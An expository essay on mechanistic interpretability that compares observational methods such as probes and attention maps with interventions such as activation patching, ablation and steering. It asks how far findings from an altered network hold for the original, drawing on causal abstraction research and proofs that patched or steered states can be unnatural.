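# Causal interventions, observational explanations and faithfulness to the original neural network

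## Two ways to explain a network: changing it and watching it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights set by training, not from rules written by a programmer. Its makers can read every weight and still not know how the network arrives at an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines success as knowing a network's mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal with it.

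*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to explain a neural network. Observational techniques read its internal state without altering it, while interventional techniques modify something inside and measure how the output changes. An intervention gives causal evidence, because the researcher made the change and can compare the result with a run that lacks it. But this evidence comes from a changed network. Researchers need an argument that the finding also holds for the original network, which people trained and use, and they disagree about how good that argument is.

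### The parts of a language model

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The layers use the same weights for every input to compute numbers called activations, which vary with the input.

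Each layer reads the current vector at a token's position and adds its own output to it. The running total, called the residual stream, is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) produce these outputs. An attention head moves information between positions by giving each earlier token a share of its attention and copying information from the tokens in proportion to those shares. An MLP transforms the vector at one position at a time. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model from OpenAI, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

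After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as likely.

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like this. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean difference of 3.56.

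### Methods that change something

In an intervention, a researcher sets an internal value or a weight and lets the rest of the computation run. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on one prompt, saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt and overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one. That activation may be a layer's whole residual stream at one position, or the output of one attention head or of a single neuron.

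Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method and suspected that this was because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the network may rely on a head's average output as a constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with the component's average over a reference set of inputs. This removes only the information that varies across the set. If every sentence in the set had repeated a name, the average would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, so they used sentences with three unrelated names. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output from a run on a different input. This is the same operation as activation patching, used to break the behaviour.

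Ablation is less precise than a well-chosen patch. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Zeroing an activation may spoil the answer because the activation encoded the landmark, or because it encoded that the sentence is in English. A patch from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the rest the same.

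A weight edit is a lasting change to the parameters, made to alter one behaviour or fact. The usual examples are ROME and MEMIT, which rewrite facts that a language model has learned.

### Methods that watch

An observational explanation uses only the inputs, activations, weights and outputs of the unaltered network. The oldest kind for transformers is the attention map, which shows how much attention a head gives to each token. On the John and Mary sentences, Wang and colleagues found a few heads in late layers that gave the correct name an average attention of 0.59, and named them Name Mover Heads. An attention map shows where a head reads from, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that it can mislead when used to explain why the network gave its answer.

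A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether a review is positive. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, discuss a hypothetical probe that predicts sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy. That result would show that a separate classifier can extract sentiment from the activations, but the network itself might not use that information.

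Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without first choosing a property to look for. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the original network's activations as sums of "features", under a penalty that keeps most features at zero on any one input. Researchers hope each feature will match something a person can name. Joshi and colleagues point out that the training objective rewards accurate, sparse reconstruction, and that many different sets of features could satisfy it. Reading the features is observation, but writing an altered feature back into the original network is an intervention.

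Direct reading of contributions uses the fact that the residual stream is a sum. Write w(Mary) and w(John) for the rows of the unembedding matrix that produce the two logits, and o(c) for what component c added to the stream at the last position. Leaving aside a rescaling step at the end, the network's preference for Mary splits into one term per component:

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = Σ over c of [w(Mary) − w(John)] · o(c)

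This is direct logit attribution, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses a version that measures the contribution of each source token through each head. Layer normalisation makes the equality slightly inexact, because its scaling factor depends on the whole vector. Researchers often correct for this by fixing the factor at its value from the run. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the contributions then summed to within 0.04 of a true margin of 4.31 logits. A related technique, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to see which tokens the state at that layer is closest to.

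Such a tally is accurate for one run but has two gaps. First, it counts only what a component writes directly towards the output. Wang and colleagues found heads that steer the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name, and a tally of direct contributions largely misses them. Second, it does not show what would happen if a component were removed. Hewitt, in the undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, grants that the contributions add up but observes that adding a vector at one layer changes what every later layer computes. Subtracting a component's term from the sum therefore does not give the output of a network without that component. For the same reason, he argues, nothing in the architecture guarantees that a logit lens reading shows what the network is about to predict.

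### One patch, worked through

The clean prompt is the John and Mary sentence. The corrupted prompt is the same sentence with Mary as the giver, so the right answer is now "John": "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to". The researcher picks one activation, such as the output of a single attention head at the last token, and copies its clean value into the corrupted run. The logit differences below are invented for illustration.

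| Run | Giver in the prompt | Head output | Logit(Mary) − logit(John) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | John | its own | 3 |
| Corrupted | Mary | its own | −3 |
| Patched | Mary | copied from the clean run | 1.5 |

The effect of the patch is

m(f(x; do(a = a′))) − m(f(x))

Here x is the prompt for the patched run, in this case the corrupted one, and f is the network, which turns a prompt into logits. The chosen activation is a, and a′ is the value copied in. The expression do(a = a′), from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that the researcher sets a to a′ instead of letting the earlier layers compute it. The metric m reduces the output to one number, here the logit difference. The effect is 1.5 − (−3) = 4.5.

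*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) divides this effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Here the gap is 6, and the patch recovers (1.5 + 3)/6 = 75% of it. A patch that only removed the bias towards John, leaving the two names equally likely, would give a logit difference of zero and still score 50%. At 75%, the network favours Mary by odds of about 4.5 to 1, compared with 20 to 1 in the clean run.

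The 4.5 is an exact measurement, and anyone who repeats the runs with the same weights will get the same number. It measures what this network does when it processes the Mary-gave prompt with one head's output taken from the John-gave prompt. But the original network is not in that mixed condition when it processes either prompt.

Researchers usually want to conclude that in the original network, on the clean prompt, this head's output is a large part of why the answer is Mary. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes patching results this way, as claims that a component "causally supports a behavior of the original network". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and credits patching with "definitive causal claims". That is fair for the patched run, but extending the conclusion to the original network also requires assuming that the later layers respond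 to the transplanted value in the patched run as they do in the run it came from.

We can check part of this assumption by patching in the opposite direction, from corrupted to clean. If the head's effect does not depend on its surroundings, this should lower the clean run's result by the same 4.5 logits, from 3 to −1.5. Suppose (again with an invented number) that it only falls to 1. The head's effect is then 4.5 logits in one setting and 2 in the other, and both measurements are correct. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call this difference, here 2 − 4.5 = −2.5, the interaction effect. It measures how much a component's influence depends on what the rest of the network is doing. They prove that it is zero when the later computation is affine (a linear map plus a constant) between the states involved, and that an upper bound on it shrinks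 as the two prompts' activations get closer.

The size of the problem varies widely with the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by importance, once for each direction of patching. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation was as low as 0.15. So the John and Mary pair above, which differs in a single word, is a favourable case.

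Heimersheim and Nanda explain the asymmetry with a toy circuit in which either of two heads is enough to produce the answer. Copying one head's clean value into the corrupted run restores the behaviour, but copying its corrupted value into the clean run doesn't break it, because the other head still produces the answer. Copying from clean to corrupted therefore tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying from corrupted to clean tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. They add that either result holds only for the kind of prompts tested.

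Even if the two directions agree, another component might pass the same test, so a successful patch does not show that the network has only one route to the answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes that the clean value may be incompatible with the corrupted context, and recommends control patches of unrelated states. A broader premise is that the states an intervention creates are realistic for the network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls this premise fundamental and often untested.

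### Three degrees of change

Joshi and colleagues write do(v = v′) for setting any part v of the system to v′, whether v is an input, an activation or the weights. This shared notation is convenient, but it doesn't show how much of the original network each intervention leaves unchanged.

A patch replaces one state during a single run and leaves the trained weights unchanged. Before the patched site, the network computes what it would normally compute on that prompt. The original network also computed the inserted value, but on another prompt, so only the combination of states is new.

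An ablation disables a component, usually across a whole set of prompts, so the results describe a network without it. Zero or mean ablation may also insert an unrealistic value, since a head may never output zero, or its own average, on a real sentence.

A weight edit changes f itself. If θ stands for the original weights and θ′ for the edited ones, the effect is m(f with θ′, on x) − m(f with θ, on x), which is defined for every input x. For example, a rank-one edit of the kind ROME makes adds the product of two vectors, uvᵀ, to one layer's weight matrix W. For an incoming activation k, the matrix's output changes from Wk to Wk + u(v · k). The edit therefore changes that layer's result for every input whose activation has some overlap with v, including inputs that have nothing to do with the edited fact. Anyone who uses the edit to learn where the original network stored the fact has to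 infer this from a permanently different network.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be good in two ways, whether it comes from changing the network or from watching it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reasons. An explanation can be one without the other. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge finds it convincing and has no reason to doubt it. Conversely, Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that a faithful explanation may seem odd to people, since a network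 may solve a problem in a way that no person would.

People can judge an explanation's plausibility by looking at it. Faithfulness is harder to judge because nobody can directly observe the network's decision process and compare the explanation with it. Researchers use proxies instead, but different proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore treats faithfulness as an open validation problem.

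Using some proxies for faithfulness also prejudges the dispute between changing and watching. Kadem and Zheng count an explanation as faithful if removing the components it names as important degrades performance and removing the others does little. This definition makes intervention the test of faithfulness, so it leaves no room to ask whether a changed network is a good guide to the original. Wang and colleagues define faithfulness more narrowly still. They call a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's components, faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model does when all the other components are mean-ablated. A circuit could pass that test even if the intact network reached most of its answers in a different way.

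## The case that only intervention shows what a network uses

A probe can decode information from a network's activations that the network never uses. Interventionists hold that observation alone can't show which information the network uses, and that a researcher has to change an activation to find out.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) give the fullest theory of this view in *Causal Abstraction*. To explain a model, they argue, is to explain why it makes the predictions it does, and for many purposes this calls for a causal explanation, which picks out the details that make a difference to the outcome. A network's weights already provide a causal explanation, but nobody can follow it. People want a short algorithm in terms they understand, but that algorithm may be a "just-so" story with no connection to what happens inside the model. Interventions are meant to establish that connection.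 Geiger and colleagues think neural networks suit this approach unusually well because a researcher can measure and set every number in a network exactly, whereas nobody can set the variables of the weather or an economy at will.

### The attention debate

Many text classifiers of the 2010s had an attention layer, and researchers often read its weights as a list of the words that had decided the answer. Jain and Wallace challenged this interpretation in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They trained recurrent networks on tasks such as sentiment classification and question answering, and found that each word's attention agreed only weakly with other measures of its importance, including how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They then held the rest of the network fixed and replaced the attention weights, either by shuffling them or by searching for very different ones.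 For many inputs, they found weights that emphasized quite different words but left the prediction almost unchanged.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero, rescaled the remaining ones, and counted how many they had to remove before the classifier's decision changed. Removing the highest weight usually did not change the decision. Removing weights in order of their gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each weight, often changed the decision after fewer removals than removing them in order of size.

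Wiegreffe and Pinter answered the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had chosen substitute attention weights independently of the layers that normally compute them, so the trained network might never be able to produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to match the original's predictions with different attention weights. These weights differed less from the original weights than Jain and Wallace's substitutes did, and they were less useful than the original weights to a simpler classifier that had to rely on them. On some datasets, though, uniform attention worked about as well as learned attention, so attention explains little there.

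Michel, Levy and Neubig removed whole attention heads from trained transformers in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019). In the encoder of a translation model, removing a single head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of 96 heads, and in half of those cases the translations got better. Nobody could have learned this from the attention maps. The other 88 heads may still do something, since the remaining heads may make up for the loss of any one.

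Both defenders and critics of attention argued by changing attention and measuring the result, and this use of intervention is probably the debate's most lasting effect on the field. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights that the network could never produce has also lasted, and now applies to activation patching.

### Which claim each kind of evidence supports

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, usually drawn as the rungs of a ladder. Joshi and colleagues apply these levels to interpretability, using refusal as their example. A language model refuses some harmful requests and complies with others, and a "jailbreak" is a prompt that gets it to comply when it should refuse.

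| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | A classifier can decode refusal from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does setting these activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
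| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | The change would have produced a refusal in this run | Whether the same goes for other prompts |

Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder does not support a claim on a higher rung. For example, a layer's activations might predict refusal very well without causing it, because earlier layers encode another concept that affects both. When a researcher sets the activations directly, the activations no longer depend on the earlier layers, so a common cause can't explain any remaining correlation with refusal.

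On this scheme, probes and sparse autoencoders give associational evidence. So do the descriptions that language models write for autoencoder features, because a description only has to predict when a feature is active. Patching, ablation and steering give interventional evidence. In steering, a researcher adds a vector to the activations to push the model towards a behaviour such as politeness. Joshi and colleagues point out that even a steering vector that works may mix several concepts, and that its success doesn't show that the model has an internal variable for politeness.

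A researcher can rerun a neural network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. This makes the counterfactual rung seem easy to reach in a network, but Joshi and colleagues list the question of when a patch amounts to a true counterfactual as open. The answer depends on what the researcher holds fixed, and in a transformer a change to the residual stream reaches everything downstream.

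In a pilot study, they compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind each. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. Their examples include probing results described with causal verbs and patching results reported as finding "the" circuit for a behaviour. They call these potential gaps, because a word like "encodes" may just be customary in the field. Still, the ladder is a stricter standard than the slogan that intervention beats observation, and much interventionist work doesn't meet it.

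### Interchange interventions step by step

Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a rule, or "mechanism", that computes its value from the values of others. A neural network is a causal model with neurons as its variables, and a simple algorithm is also a causal model. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if it is an accurate simplification of the network and stays accurate when someone intervenes.

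Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, use a task that makes a good illustration. A language model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The proposed algorithm computes two intermediate variables, "above the lower bound" and "below the upper bound", and answers "Yes" if both are true. An interchange intervention tests whether the network does the same. (The prices here are invented.)

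1. The researcher picks a base prompt, which asks if $8 lies between $2 and $5, and a source prompt, which asks if $12 lies between $10 and $15. The right answers are "No" and "Yes".
2. They guess where the network stores "below the upper bound", for example in some part R of the residual stream at one layer and position.
3. In the algorithm, they replace the base prompt's value of that variable (false) with the source prompt's value (true). The price of $8 is also above the lower bound of $2, so the algorithm now gives "Yes".
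4. In the network, they patch R from the source run into the base run and check whether the network also answers "Yes".

A single successful patch is weak evidence that R holds the intermediate variable, because R might hold the finished answer instead. A different base prompt, asking whether $1 lies between $2 and $5, can distinguish the two. The price is already below the upper bound, but it is also below the lower one. Patching in "below the upper bound: true" should therefore change nothing, and the algorithm predicts "No". If R held the finished answer, the patch would change the network's output to "Yes".

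The researcher repeats this over many pairs. The share of pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction is the interchange intervention accuracy. A perfect score means that two routes lead to the same place:

τ(M with intervention i, on x) = M* with intervention i, on τ(x)

M is the network, M* is the algorithm, and τ maps the network's values to the algorithm's. A researcher can intervene on the network and then apply τ to the result, or apply τ first and then intervene on the algorithm.

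A network rarely keeps a variable in one neuron. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore looks for a set of directions in activation space. If the rows of a matrix Q are perpendicular directions of length 1, then QᵀQ keeps the part of an activation that lies along them and I − QᵀQ keeps the rest. The patched activation is

r(patched) = (I − QᵀQ) · r(base) + QᵀQ · r(source)

DAS adjusts Q until the patched runs give the outputs that the algorithm predicts, without changing the network's weights. Because the search selects directions for producing those outputs, researchers dispute whether the network ordinarily uses every direction that DAS finds.

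### Why the changed run still tests the original

The main defence of this is the definition of an intervention. In the theory of Geiger and colleagues, an intervention replaces the mechanism of each variable the researcher sets with a constant and leaves every other mechanism as it was after training.

We can write the network's output as g(a, b), where a is the activation under study, g is the computation that follows it, and b is everything else that g takes as input. A patch replaces a with a′ and computes g(a′, b). The original network applies the same g to every prompt, so the patched output measures that network's own computation, but on a combination of inputs that g would not have received on this prompt.

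Observation can't replace this measurement. A researcher who only observes the network sees g only at the pairs (a, b) that occur together. If a and b always rise and fall together, more natural runs won't show which of them g responds to, so the researcher has to change one while holding the other fixed.

The argument also covers weight edits. A weight edit replaces one mechanism with another function, which Geiger and colleagues call a soft intervention, and leaves the other mechanisms in place. But the edit does not show that the original mechanisms behave as usual in the new combination. Grant and colleagues found that common interventions often push activations outside their natural distribution.

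### Patterns that appear without the mechanism

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis picked out regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with BERT, an early language model. They gave the model random weights, so it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in its activations correlated with the sentiment of the review, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance, probably because even random layers preserve some information about which words a sentence contains.

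They propose comparing every finding with the same analysis of randomised copies of the network:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (number of copies + 1)

The test used 20 copies, so the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, and a layer passes the usual 0.05 threshold only if it beats every copy. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer passed this test. When the probes predicted parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), the middle layers passed. In another model, Pythia-160m, the final layers passed when the probe predicted the location of places from their names. Probing can therefore find something real, but a comparison with guessing doesn't show when it has.

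This is strong evidence against uncontrolled observation, but weaker evidence for intervention than people sometimes take it to be. A comparison with random networks exposed the false positives, without any activation patching. Méloux and colleagues also report failures of causal methods, including causal abstraction, on random networks.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) combines controls with interventions to study latent reasoning models. These models replace written reasoning with a few "latent thoughts", hidden vectors that the model feeds back into itself before it answers. Earlier researchers had found suggestive patterns in these vectors. When a model called Coconut solved puzzles about paths through a graph, its thoughts appeared to hold several candidate paths and then settle on the right one, like a breadth-first search. The thoughts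 of another model, CODI, decoded to intermediate results when it solved arithmetic problems, as if it were using a scratchpad.

Aswal and colleagues trained Coconut and CODI models from GPT-2 small, together with controls. One control, "pause-as-thought", went through Coconut's training stages but used fixed learned tokens in place of the vectors that Coconut feeds back, and it also showed the search pattern. When they kept the feedback but mixed up the order of the training stages, the pattern reversed. On arithmetic, the pause tokens decoded to correct intermediate results more often than CODI's thoughts did. So the patterns don't depend on the mechanisms they were supposed to reveal.

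They then removed the thoughts at test time. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Graph puzzles | Without thoughts | Arithmetic | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed-up stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Coconut appears to search on puzzles that it solves equally well without any thoughts, but it loses most of its accuracy on arithmetic when the thoughts are removed. No decoding of the thought vectors had revealed this difference.

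The interventions are also hard to interpret. The model with mixed-up stages got better at arithmetic when its thoughts were removed, so a change in accuracy is not a simple measure of how much a model relies on them. On the graph puzzles, removing Coconut's thoughts had no effect, yet they still had some influence. When Aswal and colleagues strongly amplified the thoughts along the directions that most affect the model's loss, Coconut's answers flipped more often than after equal amplification along random directions. They tried factors of up to 100, which must produce very unusual states, and they acknowledge that such interventions can take a model outside its normal range. They treat influence under intervention as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a mechanism. These are also small models with six latent steps.

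### Predicting the unaltered network

If interventions revealed facts only about changed networks, their findings should help little in predicting what the original network does. Huang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, including the price task, the John and Mary sentences and multiple-choice exam questions. For each prompt, they tried to predict whether the model's ordinary answer would be correct. They then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter to the task, such as by adding typos or using another currency, and tried to predict the model's mistakes on the new versions.

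They score methods by AUC-ROC, the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The simplest method uses the model's confidence, and another trains a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt. Their own best method, counterfactual simulation, uses variables that earlier interventions located. It takes a variable's value from the run on the new prompt, inserts it into runs on several prompts that the model answers correctly, and checks whether the outputs change as the algorithm predicts. If they do, the model has probably computed the variable properly on the new prompt.

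The model's accuracy on the John and Mary task fell from 98% to 83% when the names came from another language. Counterfactual simulation predicted which answers were wrong with a score of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the better confidence measure and 0.607 for the probe at the end of the prompt. It did best in eight of the ten altered settings and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

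Huang and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on the located variable, which allows a cleaner comparison. On familiar prompts, this probe tied with the end-of-prompt probe on four of the five tasks. With the foreign names, it scored 0.806, while the end-of-prompt probe scored 0.607. The method and the training labels were the same, so the advantage came from probing a location that interventions had picked out. On the altered exam questions, however, the two probes scored the same.

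This is the best evidence for the interventionists, because it concerns predicting the original network's outputs on ordinary runs. But causal methods require someone to already know an algorithm for the task, and their advantage shrinks when that knowledge is limited. On the exam questions, which share little beyond their format, causal methods did no better than confidence on familiar prompts. On an instruction-following task with lengthened prompts, confidence scored higher, 0.931 to 0.860. Some early-layer locations also had high interchange intervention accuracy but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes those values easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

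### Several circuits can pass the same tests

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) accepts that interventions give more faithful evidence than correlations, but argues that they produce predictable errors. For example, they miss causes that can substitute for each other, like the two interchangeable heads in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit. This redundancy also complicates the search for a circuit, because a circuit containing either route alone will reproduce the behaviour. Exhaustive searches of toy networks, cited by Méloux and colleagues, have found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour that all pass testing.

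Even a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each shows the problem. It computes exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and it is small enough for a program to list every possible circuit in it. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post in the online series "Which Circuit is it?", applies the patching tests of sufficiency and necessity to whole circuits and adds two more:

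- *Completeness*: does the behaviour stay broken when everything outside the circuit is clean and only the circuit is corrupted?
- *Independence*: does the behaviour survive when everything outside the circuit is corrupted?

Several candidates got perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. One set of neurons scored highest on the other two tests. But the circuit could include different connections between those neurons, and the top variants tied on every test.

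Joshi and colleagues accept this kind of result and ask researchers to claim less. They say a paper should describe the whole class of explanations that the available tests can't tell apart. Their example is two iron filings, one of them magnetised. You can't tell which is which by looking at them or weighing them, but you can with a magnet. By the same reasoning, intervention is one more test of a network. It can distinguish between explanations that observation can't, but may still leave more than one. I think this reply is right, and that it gives up on finding the one true algorithm inside the network, which many interventionists wanted.

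### Flexible maps and narrow inputs

Causal abstraction also needs a map between the network and the algorithm, and the definition places few limits on how complicated that map may be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can align any network with any algorithm. As long as a layer's activations still differ from one input to the next, the map itself can compute whatever variables the algorithm needs and put each in its own place. In their experiments, such maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the John and Mary task with randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task at all.

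Researchers who use DAS restrict the map to a rotation, which rules out most of this freedom. The restriction assumes that networks store concepts along straight directions, which a high score doesn't establish. Testing the map on the randomised copies that Méloux and colleagues recommend would help researchers interpret the score, because if the map fits untrained networks as well as the trained one, its accuracy is no evidence about what training produced.

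A further difficulty remains even with a very simple map. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model with two inputs that are always both 0 or both 1. The model copies its first input to an intermediate variable and from there to the output. It does not use the second input. We can compare this model with an algorithm that copies its single input to an intermediate variable and then to its output. The map matches the algorithm's input to the model's *second* input, its intermediate variable to the model's intermediate variable, and its output to the model's output.

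This algorithm passes. If a researcher sets the intermediate variable to 1 while both inputs are 0, both the model and the algorithm output 1, and their outputs also match in the other tested cases. Yet the algorithm has the wrong input as the cause. When the inputs are 1 and 0, the model outputs 1 but the algorithm predicts 0. According to the post, the definition that Geiger and colleagues use has the same weakness.

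One commenter suggested adding the condition that the explanation holds when the two inputs are equal. The post's author replied that this makes the predictions correct but doesn't make the explanation a good account of the mechanism. That seems right, since the point of looking inside the network was to learn which input it uses. An intervention that sets the second input alone would show this. But the interventionist can then correct the mistake only by testing the network on a pair of inputs that, by assumption, never occurs in ordinary use.

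## The case that a changed network is the wrong thing to explain

Interventionists defend patching by pointing out that it leaves the later layers unchanged. Grant and colleagues accept this but note that a patch can give those layers states that no input produces. Training adjusted the layers only on states that some input produced. Given any other state, they still return an output, but nothing in training made that output meaningful, and it may happen to be the one the researcher hoped for. The researcher may then accurately measure a computation that the original network never performs.

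### Swapping natural values can create an unnatural state

Activation patching can also have this problem. Every value it inserts comes from a real run, but those values may not occur together naturally. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and its natural states fill a disc of radius r around zero, so a state (x, y) is natural if x² + y² ≤ r².

1. Take (r, 0) as the source and (0, r) as the target. Both lie on the edge of the disc, so both are natural.
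2. Copy the first neuron's value from the source into the target. The result is (r, r).
3. Its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, or about 1.41r, which is outside the disc.
4. No swap can go further. The copied value is at most r in size, and so is the value that stays, so the squared distance is at most 2r².

This proves that a swap can produce a point outside the disc, but most swaps don't. If we draw both points uniformly at random from the disc, the probability that the swapped point lands outside is 1/2 − 4/π², or about 9.5%.

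Grant and colleagues prove a version for any number of neurons. If a set of states contains every state that patching can make from its members, it must contain every combination of the values that each neuron takes somewhere in the set. Patching can build any such combination by starting from a state with the right first value, copying in the second value from a state that has it, then the third, and so on. Each step stays inside the set. Patching is therefore safe only if every combination of naturally occurring values also occurs naturally. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes, which rules out a ball or a tilted box.

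DAS rotates the axes before swapping, but this only changes how the box would have to be oriented. Patching the whole residual stream at one position inserts a vector that really occurred, but the same argument applies to its combination with the states at other positions.

The theorem is a problem for interventionists because the interventions that can teach us more than observation could are exactly the ones that create unnatural states. Interventionists intervene because some values in a network always occur together, so observation can't separate their effects. Values tied together like this don't form a box, since some combinations of them never occur naturally. If every combination did occur naturally, a researcher could in principle find a prompt for each one and observe the result without intervening.

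### How far real interventions go

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and nobody knows the exact shape of the set they form. Grant and colleagues therefore compared samples of natural and intervened states, using the earth mover's distance. This is the smallest average distance by which you would have to move the points of one sample to turn it into the other:

EMD(H, Ĥ) = minimum over pairings of (1/N) Σ ‖h − ĥ‖

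H contains N natural states h, and Ĥ contains N intervened states ĥ. Two samples of natural states also differ a little, so they subtracted the distance between natural samples as a baseline. They applied the measure to three methods:

- *Mean-difference patching* adds the difference between two groups' average activations to a state. They repeated an experiment by Feng and Steinhardt on how a language model keeps track of which attribute belongs to which entity. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 100 contexts and four token positions, and averaged the distance over all layers.
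- *Sparse autoencoders* replace an activation with a reconstruction. They compared 2,000 reconstructions at layer 25 of the same model with natural states.
- *DAS* swaps learned directions between runs. They reran a published experiment in which a Llama-based model judges prices, and compared 1,000 patched states with natural ones.

Divergence appeared with all three methods, even where the interventions changed the model's behaviour as intended. On plots of the two directions with the most variation, the natural and intervened states formed separate clouds. But the layers with the largest measured distances were not always the ones that diverged most on the plots, so the size of a distance is hard to interpret. Some divergence is also expected with an autoencoder, because no autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly. These results show that the states differ, but not that the later layers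 respond to them differently.

In steering, a researcher chooses the size of the change, so it can be much larger. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, built vectors by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts with worked examples of a task. They then added each vector to runs in which the examples were scrambled. One vector made a Qwen model turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and another made a Llama model translate English into Spanish.

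Shih and colleagues measured how much the activation naturally changed between the scrambled prompt and the correct one. The Qwen vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change, and the Llama vector was 26 times as long. When they shrank the vectors to the size of a natural change, the effect almost disappeared. Replacing the activation at that layer with the one from the correct prompt produced less than 2% of the gain from patching that layer and every later one. So the successful vectors did not work by recreating the state the model is normally in when it does the task. They chose these two settings because steering worked well there, so the ratios may not be typical.

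*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) goes further than these measurements by proving that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. There are only countably many prompts, so the activations they produce are scattered points in a continuous space, and a steering vector has zero probability of matching one by chance. Even a vector chosen to match one of these activations at one token will almost surely miss at the next. The theorem assumes that training began from ordinary random weights, which is true of the models in use.

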